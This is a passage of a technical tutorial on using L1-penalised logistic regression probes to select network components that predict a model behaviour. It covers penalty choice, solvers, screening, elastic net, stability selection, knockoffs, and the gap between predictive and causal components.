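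When the columns are standardised and the classes are balanced, a component's starting score is half the number of runs times its correlation with the label. With 2,000 runs, a correlation of 0.4 gives a score of 400 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 100. In a table of 348,160 unrelated columns, about three would have correlations stronger than 0.1 by chance, so a penalty much below 100 risks selecting components unrelated to the label. This is only a rough guide, because scores due to chance also shrink as the prediction errors shrink.

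### λ and C

Many software packages take $C$, the inverse of the penalty strength, instead of $\lambda$. In *LogisticRegression*, from the Python library scikit-learn, $C = 1/\lambda$ for the objective above, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. Blicharz and Grunwald used $C = 0.005$, which is $\lambda = 200$. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses the default, $C = 1$, which is $\lambda = 1$.

The same $C$ is usually less strict on a larger dataset because scores are sums over runs. Twice as many runs of the same kind give scores about twice as large, so a $C$ copied from a smaller study will usually select more components than it did there. If the software averages the loss over the $n$ runs instead of summing it, $\lambda$ has to be divided by $n$ to give the same fit.

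On 2,000 balanced runs with standardised columns, about 96% of pure-noise columns would have a starting score above 1. A fit with $\lambda = 1$ can still return a list that looks short, because an L1 fit never selects more components than there are runs, barring exact coincidences. With 300 runs and 348,160 columns, the fit must select fewer than 0.1% of the columns, whatever the network does. A small percentage is therefore weak evidence that few components matter, unless the number selected is also far below the number of runs.

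### Cross-validation and its bias towards long lists

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by fitting the probe at many values and comparing them by cross-validation. The R package glmnet starts at $\lambda_{\max}$ and takes 100 values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* describes. For cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, keeping all the timesteps of a run in the same part. Each part serves once as the test set for probes fitted on the other four, and researchers pick the $\lambda$ with the lowest average test loss.

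The $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions is usually too small for choosing components, because the penalty both selects components and shrinks their coefficients. Good prediction requires little shrinkage, and a penalty weak enough for that also selects components that fit only noise.

A simplified case shows how large the problem can be. A linear regression has 1,000 uncorrelated components, of which 10 have a true effect of 5 and the rest have none. Each estimated effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Here the Lasso moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed threshold and drops any that reach zero. The threshold that minimises total squared error, and so predicts best, is about 1.95. It keeps all 10 real components and about 51 useless ones. A threshold of 3.3 would keep only one useless component on average, but it would shrink the real effects so much that the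 squared error would nearly double, from 61 to 117.

One remedy is to accept slightly worse predictions. *Fractional ridge regression* describes a glmnet option that adds one standard error to the lowest test loss and takes the strongest penalty whose loss is still below that limit. If the lowest loss is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.02, the limit is 0.42, so a stronger penalty with a loss of 0.415 would qualify. This shortens the list of components but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are right.

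Another remedy is to choose the penalty by how consistent the selected sets are. Blicharz and Grunwald measured this by Jaccard overlap, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They tried a grid of penalties and sample sizes on the texts of six generators, requiring at least 50 dimensions per fit, and kept the setting with the highest overlap for its worst generator, 0.676. Consistency suits a study of components better than accuracy does, but the model can select a noise-free correlate of the behaviour as consistently as a cause.

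The rule for choosing $\lambda$ should depend on what the regression is for. Someone building an alarm can use the cross-validated $\lambda$ without worrying about the extra components it selects, but someone planning to intervene on the selected components needs a stricter penalty and should report how the set changes over a range of penalties.

### Refitting on the selected set

An L1 penalty both selects components and shrinks their coefficients, and refitting reduces the shrinkage. The researcher uses a strong L1 penalty to choose the components, discards the resulting coefficients, and fits a new probe to the chosen columns with little or no penalty. In the example with 1,000 components, refitting after a threshold of 3.3 reduces the total squared error to about 31, half the Lasso's lowest error. The list then has ten or eleven components, of which one, on average, is useless.

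A refit with no penalty fails when the selected set separates the classes perfectly, as component A does in the eight-run example. A weak squared penalty prevents this. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) takes this approach in a linear regression that predicts the responses of biological neurons from the units of an artificial network. It fits the Lasso at 200 penalties spanning eight orders of magnitude, picks the fits closest to ten target sizes between 5 and 1,000 units, and refits each selection with a squared penalty. This gives a curve of accuracy against the number of units, which is more informative than the accuracy at one arbitrary size.

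The refitted probe must be scored on runs that were not used for selection. Selection can include useless components that happen to match the labels of the training runs, and refitting removes the shrinkage that would have limited their influence.

Blicharz and Grunwald report 90.5–98.8% accuracy for a separate probe with a squared penalty that uses all 9,216 dimensions, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure for the selected dimensions. A probe restricted to the 45–62 dimensions that at least 80% of their fits selected was 86.5–97.2% accurate. Those few dimensions therefore hold most of the information that a linear probe can use.

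### Solvers and the intercept

Glmnet uses coordinate descent, which *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* describes as optimising each coefficient in turn while holding the others fixed. At each step the best value may be exactly zero. The solver cycles through the coefficients until they stop changing.

Scikit-learn has long offered two solvers for the L1 penalty, liblinear and saga. Liblinear treats the constant $\beta_0$ as the coefficient of an extra column and penalises it with the others. Suppose 200 of 2,000 runs show the behaviour and $\lambda$ is 200. With no component selected, the probe should predict 10% for every run, but the penalty on the constant raises the prediction to 20%. A component with an activation of about 5 on every run carries no information about the behaviour, yet its score is then about −1,000, much larger in magnitude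 than the penalty. It therefore enters the selected set, with a negative coefficient that lowers the predictions as the constant should have done. If the constant is not penalised, the errors add up to zero and that component's score is about zero too.

Centring every column removes most of this problem, and balanced classes also help. Blicharz and Grunwald used liblinear on balanced classes. A researcher who must use liblinear on unbalanced classes can raise `intercept_scaling` to weaken the penalty on the intercept.

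Saga does not penalise the constant term, but it converges quickly only if the columns have similar scales. A solver that stops before converging can select the wrong components. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* mostly uses saga with a limit of 1,000 iterations and a tolerance of 10⁻³, ten times looser than scikit-learn's default. Any fit can be checked against the optimality condition by computing each component's score from the final predictions. The solver has not converged if the score's absolute value is clearly above $\lambda$ for an unselected component, or clearly different from $\lambda$ for a selected one.

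Scikit-learn 1.10 replaces the $C$ parameter of *LogisticRegression* with `alpha`, which equals $1/C$ and therefore $\lambda$. It also deprecates the liblinear solver and adds `newton-cd`, a coordinate-descent solver suited to data with more columns than runs. Anyone repeating an older study should record the scikit-learn version as well as the penalty.

### Screening columns before the fit

The table of 2,000 runs and 348,160 columns grows to 5.6 gigabytes at the eight bytes per number that most of scikit-learn's solvers require. Researchers often discard most of the columns before fitting. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) started from about 512,000 latents of an OpenAI model. They ranked the latents by the absolute difference in average activation between the two classes and passed only the top ones to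 the probe. They tuned the number passed on and $C$ together, since both affect how many latents end up with nonzero weights, and found that 1,000 latents and $C = 0.1$ worked well across their tasks. They saw no difference in performance between L1 and squared penalties, so the main reason to prefer L1 for a monitor is that it gives a shorter list of latents.

Ranking columns one at a time can discard a component that helps only in combination with another. Suppose one component responds to both the behaviour and the topic, and a second responds to the topic alone. The second has the same average in both classes, so the screen drops it, even though subtracting it from the first would give a cleaner signal of the behaviour.

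*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models, screens by layer, comparing combinations of layers and keeping the one whose linear probe is most accurate. This leaves 9 layers in the smaller model and 11 in the larger. The regression can't select anything from the excluded layers, so their absence from its selected set isn't evidence that they are unimportant. The accuracy of the chosen combination needs to be measured on fresh runs, as it does when picking the best layer and timestep.

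The same caution applies to any screen that uses the labels. If a researcher ranks 500,000 random columns using the labels from all the runs, keeps the best 1,000 and only then cross-validates, the probe can appear almost perfect because the test labels influenced which columns were kept. The researcher has to repeat the screen within each training set.

Tibshirani and colleagues devised a rule for setting components aside before fitting. After fitting the probe at a penalty $\lambda_0$, they move to a slightly smaller $\lambda$ and set aside every component whose score is below $2\lambda - \lambda_0$. In the eight-run example, lowering the penalty from 4 to 3.6 gives a cut-off of 3.2, so B, with a score of 3, is set aside. They fit the remaining components, then check the optimality condition for every component, including those set aside. If any violate it, they add them back and refit.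 This check catches any component wrongly set aside, so the result is the exact L1 solution. Such mistakes were rare, and there were none in simulations with 100 cases and 500 or 1,000 predictors.

### The elastic net and the group Lasso

When several components carry nearly the same information, the L1 penalty tends to pick one and leave out the rest, and small changes in the data can change the choice. The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty:

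$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The squared term penalises one large coefficient more than several moderate ones, so similar components tend to enter together. In the eight-run example with both weights at 1, A gets a coefficient of about 0.94 and B gets about 0.29. With the L1 term alone at the same weight, A gets 1.95 and B gets zero. The elastic net still excludes weak components because its penalty keeps the corner at zero. However, it adds a second setting to choose and produces a longer list of selected components.

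The group Lasso is useful when each component has one column per timestep. It penalises the combined size of all the coefficients of a component:

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{t} \beta_{gt}^2}$$

Here $g$ runs over components and $t$ over timesteps. The square root creates a corner where all of a component's coefficients are zero, so the fit either drops the component at every timestep or keeps it at every timestep. The coefficients all stay at zero as long as the square root of the sum of the component's squared scores is at most $\lambda$.

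The group penalty favours persistent signals. Suppose that, before any component enters the model, component D has a score of 3 at each of four timesteps, and component E has a score of 4.5 at one and zero at the others. Under the ordinary penalty with $\lambda = 4$, E can enter and D can't. Under the group penalty with $\lambda = 5$, only D can enter, because its combined score is 6 and E's is 4.5. The group Lasso avoids an arbitrary choice between denoising steps 12 and 13, but it doesn't show at which step a component matters.

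Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, used such groups to choose the inputs of a neural network, treating all the weights leaving an input as one group. They cite earlier findings that both the Lasso and the group Lasso can fail to converge on the right inputs as the amount of data grows. They therefore fit the model a second time, with a much heavier penalty on inputs whose weights were small in the first fit. They prove that this adaptive version finds the right inputs given enough data, provided that the network has a single hidden layer and that a network of that form generated the data. A researcher predicting a language model's behaviour has no comparable guarantee.

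### Fixing the number of components

A researcher can also fix the number of components, $k$, in advance, rather than choosing a penalty and seeing how many remain. Gurnee and colleagues used this method, called k-sparse probing, in a 2023 study. Finding the best $k$ components is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 9 × 10¹⁷ sets of five.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways around this. The simplest methods rank neurons individually by the difference in average activation between the classes, mutual information with the label, or the size of their coefficients in an L1-penalised probe. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients and refits with fewer, until $k$ remain. For small $k$, they also used an algorithm that finds a provably optimal set. To save time, they ran adaptive thresholding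 and the optimal algorithm only on neurons preselected for their large difference in average activation, so the set is provably optimal only among those neurons, not across the whole layer. Every method ended with a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons.

Blicharz and Grunwald use L1 selection followed by a probe with a squared penalty. They credit the procedure to this study, but L1 ranking was only one of the options the study examined.

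Fixing $k$ makes it easier to compare the selected components with random sets of the same size. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) selects between 4 and 256 neurons to detect factual hallucinations and compares each selection with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. On some datasets the selected neurons did better when $k$ was small, but the advantage shrank as $k$ grew, because a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the same signal. The selected neurons therefore make a compact detector, but other neurons also hold the information.

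Even when $k = 1$ and the probe is accurate, the component it selects may respond mainly to something other than the target. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used 1,500 two-word phrases to compare neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using few active features at a time. The neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text on which the chosen neurons were most active contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. Reading a component's most active examples takes a few minutes and should follow any fit with a small $k$.

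### Reading a coefficient

A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of the behaviour when the component's activation is one unit higher and the other selected components stay the same. The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. In the eight-run example at $\lambda = 2$, each unit of A multiplies the odds by 3. Going from −1 to +1 is two units, so the odds go from 1/3 to 3, and the probability from 0.25 to 0.75. After standardising, one unit is one standard deviation, and dividing the coefficient by that standard deviation converts it to the original units.

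A coefficient's value depends on the penalty, which shrinks it, and on which other components are in the probe. If two selected components nearly always rise and fall together, there are few runs in which one changes without the other, so their separate coefficients are poorly determined. The coefficient is also estimated from runs in which the component's activation happened to differ, so it does not predict what altering the component would do.

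*Rewriting or Reweighting?* keeps only the components with positive coefficients, which leaves out those whose activity predicts the absence of repetition or sycophancy. The original accuracy came from the full probe, including the components left out. A negative coefficient may also have been correcting a positive one, as with the component that responds only to the topic. Measuring how well the positive components predict by themselves requires refitting the probe on them alone and testing it on held-out runs.

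## Checking whether the selected set is stable and unique

Before interpreting the list of components that a fit selects, a researcher needs to know whether another sample of runs would give the same list, and whether components outside the list predict the behaviour equally well. Both depend largely on how strongly the components correlate with one another.

### Identical and nearly identical components

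Suppose two components have the same activation on every run, and predictions are best when their coefficients sum to 2. Every way of splitting the 2 between them gives the same predictions, so only the penalty can favour one split over another.

| Coefficients | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 10 |

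Kremers (2024) notes in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability* that when two columns are identical, the L1 penalty is the same for every split of the weight in which the signs agree, while a squared penalty is lowest when the columns share the weight equally. The L1 solution therefore depends on the solver. Coordinate descent starting from zero gives the whole coefficient to whichever column it reaches first. That step lowers both columns' scores to exactly λ, so the second coefficient stays at zero. Reordering the columns would change which component the researcher reports.

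Two different lasso solutions rarely tie exactly at the same penalty. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) reviews a proof that the L1 solution is unique with probability one if the predictor columns come from a continuous distribution, however many columns there are. The result also covers logistic regression. Ties can occur when columns are discrete or have been processed, which matters for sparse-autoencoder latents. For example, two latents that are active only on the same single run become identical columns after standardising, whatever their activations on that run. In one of Tibshirani's examples, with five observations and ten predictors, one algorithm kept four predictors and another kept three at the same penalty. Tied solutions always make the same predictions, and no predictor has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another.

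A solution that is unique for one set of runs can still be unstable, because another set may give a different one. Suppose that, over unlimited runs, component A has a correlation of 0.400 with the label, component B has one of 0.398, and A and B are correlated at 0.97. In a sample of 2,000 runs, chance moves the gap between the two measured correlations by about 0.005, more than twice the real difference. In about one sample in three, B has the higher measured correlation and enters the probe first, often keeping A out. Rosenberg (2018) gives a lecture example with two groups of three near-copies, correlated at about 0.97 within each group. The Lasso appears to divide weight within a group almost arbitrarily.

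The elastic net reduces this problem by giving highly correlated features similar coefficients (Breheny, lecture notes). Zou and Hastie (2005) call this a grouping effect in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. For two standardised components with positive coefficients and a correlation of $\rho$, the largest possible gap between the coefficients is proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the weight of the squared penalty, so the gap shrinks to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1.

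### When the Lasso recovers the right components

Near-copies are not the only source of error. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, studied when the Lasso finds the right predictors given enough data. They assumed that a linear equation with a few non-zero coefficients generated the data, and called the predictors in that equation the true model. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition:

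$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\right| < 1$$

$C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the true components, $C_{21}$ contains the correlations between the other components and the true ones, and $\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})$ contains +1 or −1 for each true component, depending on the direction of its effect. The inequality must hold for every component outside the true set. We can check each one by predicting its activation from the true components with linear regression, flipping the sign of each coefficient whose true component has a negative effect, and adding up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed number of components, the Lasso can't reliably recover the true set without this condition, and that a slightly stricter version, which keeps the total a fixed margin inside those limits, is sufficient.

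One of their examples has two independent true components, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a useless one built from them:

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{noise}$$

If both true effects are positive, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the condition fails. In a fit containing only $x_1$ and $x_2$, each has a score of λ, as defined in the previous section. Since $x_3$ is two-thirds of $x_1$ plus two-thirds of $x_2$ plus noise, its score is about 4λ/3, which is too high for its coefficient to stay at zero. With 1,000 observations, the Lasso selected $x_3$ first and never dropped it, even though $x_3$ is not a near-copy of either true component and has a correlation of only 0.67 with each. More data would not help. If one true effect is negative, the two scores are λ and −λ, the total is zero, and the Lasso excludes $x_3$ at the right penalty.

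Activations are likely to violate this condition because each dimension of a late layer's state is a sum of what earlier layers wrote to it. If several earlier components each carry part of the signal that predicts the behaviour, a later dimension that sums those parts has the same form as $x_3$. Suppose it sums $m$ independent signals of equal size, all with positive effects on the behaviour, plus unrelated variation. The condition then fails whenever the signals account for more than $1/m$ of the dimension's variance. With ten signals, nearly 90% of the variance can be unrelated and the regression can still select the dimension in place of its sources. The same can happen over time, when an attention head averages information from earlier tokens or a late denoising step carries forward what several early steps produced.

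The condition can hold even when some correlations are high. Zhao and Yu showed that it holds for any number of true components if correlations fall off with distance as $\rho, \rho^2, \rho^3$ and so on, as might happen with a component that changes slowly from one timestep to the next. It also holds if no correlation exceeds $c/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of true components and $c$ is a constant below 1. But with 50 true components this limit is about 0.01, which is smaller than the chance correlation of about 0.02 that two unrelated columns typically have over 2,000 runs.

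Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition held. With 32 predictors, 4 of them true, it held in 83.1% of cases. With 256 predictors, it held in 19.5% of cases when 32 were true and in none when 64 were. These percentages don't carry over directly to a logistic probe on real activations, because they come from random matrices and linear regression. But the trend with size is discouraging for tables with hundreds of thousands of columns.

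When the condition fails, the Lasso usually selects extra components. It shrinks the true coefficients, and correlated components enter to make up for the shrinkage. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes the Lasso's tendency to include many false positives to the failure of this condition in high dimensions. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) therefore recommends using the Lasso as a filter to narrow the candidates before a second round of selection.

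Nobody can check the condition directly without knowing the true set, but a researcher can test whether the selection procedure recovers a known set from the same table. The researcher picks 50 recorded columns at random, generates artificial labels from them with the logistic formula, and runs the whole procedure on those labels. If it returns 45 of the 50 and few others, the correlations in the table do not prevent recovery. If it returns 20 of the 50 and 60 others, there is little reason to trust the particular components it selects with the real labels. The result depends on the assumed number of components and the strength of their effects, so the researcher repeats the test with several values of each.

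### Correlation with unselected components

The check that takes the least computation on a real selected set is to correlate each selected column with every unselected one and record the highest correlation. With 2,000 runs and 348,160 columns, chance would give a highest correlation of about 0.1. A selected component whose highest correlation is not far above 0.1 has no obvious substitute, while one with a correlation of 0.95 with an unselected component is interchangeable with that component for most purposes.

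Two components that both predict the label will correlate for that reason alone. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.64. Computing the correlations separately for runs with and without the behaviour removes this effect.

Researchers often use a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.9, but no theory supports either number, and in Zhao and Yu's example the Lasso selected wrongly with correlations of only 0.67. A stronger check is to predict each selected component from many unselected ones together and measure the share of its variance explained on held-out runs. In Zhao and Yu's example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together explain 89% of the variance of $x_3$.

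### Refitting on resampled runs

To measure stability, a researcher draws half of the runs at random, keeping all timesteps of a run together, and repeats the whole fit, including any screening of columns. With half the runs, the researcher must also halve λ (or double $C$) to keep the penalty equally strong. After 50 or 100 repetitions, the researcher computes the Jaccard overlap between pairs of selected sets. Two sets of 70 components that share 35 have an overlap of 35/105, or 0.33. The overlap of 0.676 that Blicharz and Grunwald obtained for their worst generator means that two sets of equal size share about 81% of their members. Random sets of 70 from a table of 348,160 columns would almost never share a member, so even an overlap of 0.2 is far above chance, but it means that two-thirds of the list changes from one fit to the next. A researcher who wants to name individual components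 needs an overlap close to 1. Cut-offs such as 0.5 or 0.7 are conventions.

Two random halves drawn independently share about half of their runs, which raises the overlap between the sets selected from them. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a variant by Shah and Samworth that draws halves in pairs with no runs in common, which makes the comparison stricter. But every half still comes from the same prompts and the same judge, so a component that follows the topic of the prompts can appear in every fit. Repeating the study on newly written prompts tests for this.

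Low overlap can mean that the fits are selecting noise, or that they are selecting the same signal through different but nearly identical columns. To find out which, the researcher can group columns with a correlation above, say, 0.9 and recompute the overlap between fits using groups instead of individual columns. If the overlap rises from 0.3 to 0.8, for example, the signal is stable and only the choice of component within each group is arbitrary.

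### Comparing rankings and removing the selected set

Another check is to fit a second probe to all the columns with a squared penalty and rank the components by coefficient size. Suppose five near-copies carry a signal with a total coefficient of 1.0, and a sixth, independent component has a coefficient of 0.5. The L1 fit may give one near-copy the full 1.0 and rank it first, whereas the squared penalty gives each near-copy about 0.2 and ranks the independent component above all five.

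If 40 of the 50 selected components are also in the top 50 of the second ranking, the selection depends little on the type of penalty. A selected component that ranks 5,000th there probably shares its signal with many others, which the correlation check can identify. The cutoff of 50 is arbitrary and both rankings change with penalty strength, so the researcher should compare the rankings over a range of cutoffs and penalty strengths.

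The removal check tests uniqueness most directly. The researcher deletes the selected columns from the table, chooses a new penalty, refits the probe and scores it on held-out runs. Suppose the original 70 components predict the behaviour with 92% accuracy. If the probe still reaches 91% without them, the remaining components hold nearly all the information, and the original list was one of several that would have predicted the behaviour about as well. If accuracy falls to 60%, and a classifier given only the prompt's topic and length reaches 58%, then little of the signal that a linear probe can use lies outside the list.

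There is no standard for how large the drop in accuracy should be. Repeating the removal until accuracy falls to the level of the simple classifier is more informative than removing one list, because it shows how many separate lists the table contains. With layer states, deleting one dimension after layer 12 leaves almost the same numbers in the table at layers 11 and 13, so a fair test deletes that dimension in the neighbouring layers too. The check changes only the table and leaves the network intact, so it does not show which components the network uses.

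### Random sets and the grammaticality study

A selected set should also predict better than random sets of the same size. The researcher draws each random set from the same layers in the same proportions, refits a probe with a squared penalty on it, and scores it on the same held-out runs. For sparse-autoencoder latents, the random sets should also match the selected latents in how often they are active, since a latent that is zero on almost every run can't predict much. The selected set should score well above the best random set, and a score within the range of the random scores is a bad result. Researchers commonly use 30 random sets, but this is a small number, because a selected set that is no better than random would still beat all 30 about once in 31 tries. Lowering that chance to 1% takes 99 sets.

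Wang, Qiu and colleagues made this comparison for six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting or deleting one to five words or shuffling a run of five. They recorded the state after every layer at the last token of each sentence, joined the layers into one table, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression. They adjusted the penalty until the fit kept 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the dimensions, which they call neurons, and then fitted an L2-penalised probe to only those dimensions. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to 30 random subsets of each size and averaged the results.

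In Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers have 4,096 dimensions each, these percentages correspond to about 14 to 656 dimensions. In the smallest model, 0.01% is only 4 dimensions. Wang and colleagues tested the probes on collections of sentences that linguists had written or labelled, including BLiMP, which has 134,000 sentences. They report that the probes worked well even at 0.01%. The random subsets also performed well above chance, and the gap between selected and random dimensions widened as the subsets shrank. They plot this comparison but don't state the scores. Their ordinary probes, which used every dimension of the best single layer, reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the probability the model gives the sentence.

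Wang and colleagues conclude that information about grammaticality is spread across most layers, that a small subset carries a disproportionate share, and that grammaticality can "potentially be localized to a handful of neurons". As in *NeuroActiSep*, random subsets also succeeded, which counts against strict localisation. The compact detector is at least fairly robust, since the test sentences were very different from the artificially damaged ones used for training.

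The locations of the selected dimensions are also hard to interpret. The dimensions were concentrated in the last layer, whereas probes on whole layers did best in the middle of the network. A sparse fit can select many dimensions from a layer where single dimensions are informative, even if another layer holds more information in total. Wang and colleagues report no refits on resampled data and no removal test, so it's unclear whether a fit to a second sample of sentences would select the same 14 dimensions or how well a probe would do without them.

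### Stability selection

Stability selection turns repeated fitting into a selection rule. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, fit the Lasso to about 100 random halves of the data, count how often each component appears, and keep those that appear in more than a set fraction of the fits. They recommend a threshold $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that results vary little within that range. Their theorem limits the expected number of false selections, $E(V)$:

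$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

Here $q$ is the average number of components per fit and $p$ is the number of candidates. With 9,216 candidates, 74 components per fit and a threshold of 0.8, the limit is about one false selection. With 348,160 candidates and a threshold of 0.9, each fit can select about 528 components before the limit exceeds one. When there are more columns than runs, the 100 fits take about three times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation.

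The theorem assumes that the original method is no worse than random guessing and that noise components are exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that in practice the second assumption means every noise component is equally likely to be selected. Activations probably violate this assumption, because noise components that correlate with a real signal are selected more often than others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than they would like, but found that the limit held up well in their tests on real data.

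One of those tests used 4,088 gene measurements from 115 bacterial samples. It left six genes intact and shuffled the other 4,082 across samples, which broke any link with the outcome. A cross-validated Lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Four of the intact genes appeared in the repeated fits more often than any shuffled gene.

A variant called the randomised Lasso put all six first. It multiplies each component's penalty by a random factor in every fit, which helps when the irrepresentable condition fails. In Zhao and Yu's example, $x_3$ has a score of 4λ/3 and would appear in almost every ordinary fit, so plain stability selection would keep it. If its penalty doubles to 2λ while those of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay the same, its score is below its penalty and it stays out. Over many fits, $x_3$ appears less often than the true components. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised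 Lasso can recover the true set under a weaker condition on the correlations, if the true effects are large enough.

Near-copies cause the opposite error. If two of them alternate, each appears in about half of the fits, and a threshold of 0.6 discards both even though the signal they share was present every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting instead how often at least one member of a related set appears, which would give this pair a score close to 100%.

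### Knockoffs and p-values

Barber and Candès introduced another approach in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of the selected variables that do not belong to the true model. For each component, the researcher constructs an artificial column, its knockoff, without using the labels. The knockoffs correlate with one another as the originals do, and each one correlates with the other originals as its own original does. The researcher then fits the Lasso to the originals and knockoffs together and computes a difference for each pair, for example

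$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the knockoff's coefficient. For a useless component, the original and the knockoff are equally likely to have the larger coefficient. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. If 50 components beat their knockoffs by at least some margin and 4 knockoffs beat their originals by as much, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%. The researcher uses the smallest margin that keeps this estimate below the chosen limit. *Power analysis of knockoff filters for correlated designs* (2019) describes the knockoff as a benchmark for how much of a coefficient comes from the component's own link with the outcome and how much from its correlation with other variables.

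The original method is for linear regression and needs at least as many observations as variables, so it cannot handle 348,160 columns with only 2,000 runs. A later version by Candès and colleagues, which *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) cites, removes that limit but requires a good model of the joint distribution of the activations, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Knockoffs also work poorly when variables are near-copies of each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.97, A's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.97 with B, which forces its correlation with A to be at least 0.88. A is then hard to distinguish from its knockoff, and the method may select neither A nor B. Methods such as *A Prototype Knockoff Filter for Group Selection with FDR Control* (2017) test groups of variables instead, which works better for near-copies.

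Some researchers instead refit an ordinary logistic regression to the selected components and report its p-values. These p-values are calculated as if the researcher had chosen the components before seeing the labels, but the refit uses the same data that the researcher used to choose them. In a table of 2,000 runs and 348,160 columns unrelated to the label, the column with the strongest correlation would typically have a p-value of about 3 in a million by chance alone.

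*Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) corrects p-values for the selection step by comparing the observed result only with outcomes that would have led to the same selection. The corrected p-values are exact for linear regression with normally distributed noise, but not for yes-or-no labels. For a behaviour, selecting components on half of the runs and computing p-values on the other half is simpler, but leaves a smaller sample for each step.

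Resampling, stability selection, knockoffs and corrected p-values all control errors about association. Under these methods, a false discovery is a component that adds nothing to the prediction of the label given the other columns, so a component with no causal effect can be a true discovery. The low-fuel lamp would pass all of these tests if nobody recorded the fuel level. Similarly, a component can pass because another component, in a layer the researcher didn't record, drives both it and the behaviour.

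## Why a component that predicts a behaviour may not cause it

A component can have a large regression coefficient even if intervening on it does not change the behaviour, and a coefficient of zero even if intervening on it changes the behaviour substantially.

### A copy that nothing reads

Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever A1 + A2 + A3 exceeds 2, where A1, A2 and A3 are the activations of three components. These activations vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The activation of a fourth component, B, equals the same sum, but nothing later in the network reads B.

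To keep the arithmetic simple, let a linear regression predict the total itself. It can do this perfectly with a coefficient of 1 on each of the three causes, or with B alone. B has a standard deviation of √3, so after standardising it needs a coefficient of 1.73. The L1 penalty is proportional to 3 for the three causes and to 1.73 for B, so the Lasso selects only B and gives every cause a coefficient of exactly zero. More runs would not change this, and an L1-penalised logistic regression on the yes-or-no label would also select only B.

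The behaviour occurs on 12.4% of runs. Setting B to zero leaves the rate at 12.4%. Holding A1 at its average lowers the rate to 7.9%, and holding all three causes at their averages stops the behaviour.

The Lasso still selects B when B is a noisy copy, provided the variance of the unrelated noise is at most twice the variance of the total. This follows from the irrepresentable condition in the previous section.

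Real networks seem to contain such information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer's state could still identify the correct candidate on 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% by chance, so the state contained the answer even when the model did not give it.

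### A component that cancels noise

Suppose a signal s determines the behaviour, and a disturbance d is independent of s. Both have a variance of 1. Component x1 has the activation s + d, and component x2 has the activation d. By itself, x2 carries no information about the behaviour. But x1 − x2 equals s, so the two components together predict s perfectly. x1 alone accounts for half of the variance in s.

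For example, suppose s and d are each either +1 or −1. If x1 is 2, s must be +1, and if x1 is −2, s must be −1. If x1 is 0, s could be either, and we need x2 to tell which.

A Lasso that minimises half the average squared error plus the penalty gives these coefficients, with the columns in their original units:

| λ | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
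| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| close to 0 | 1 | −1 |

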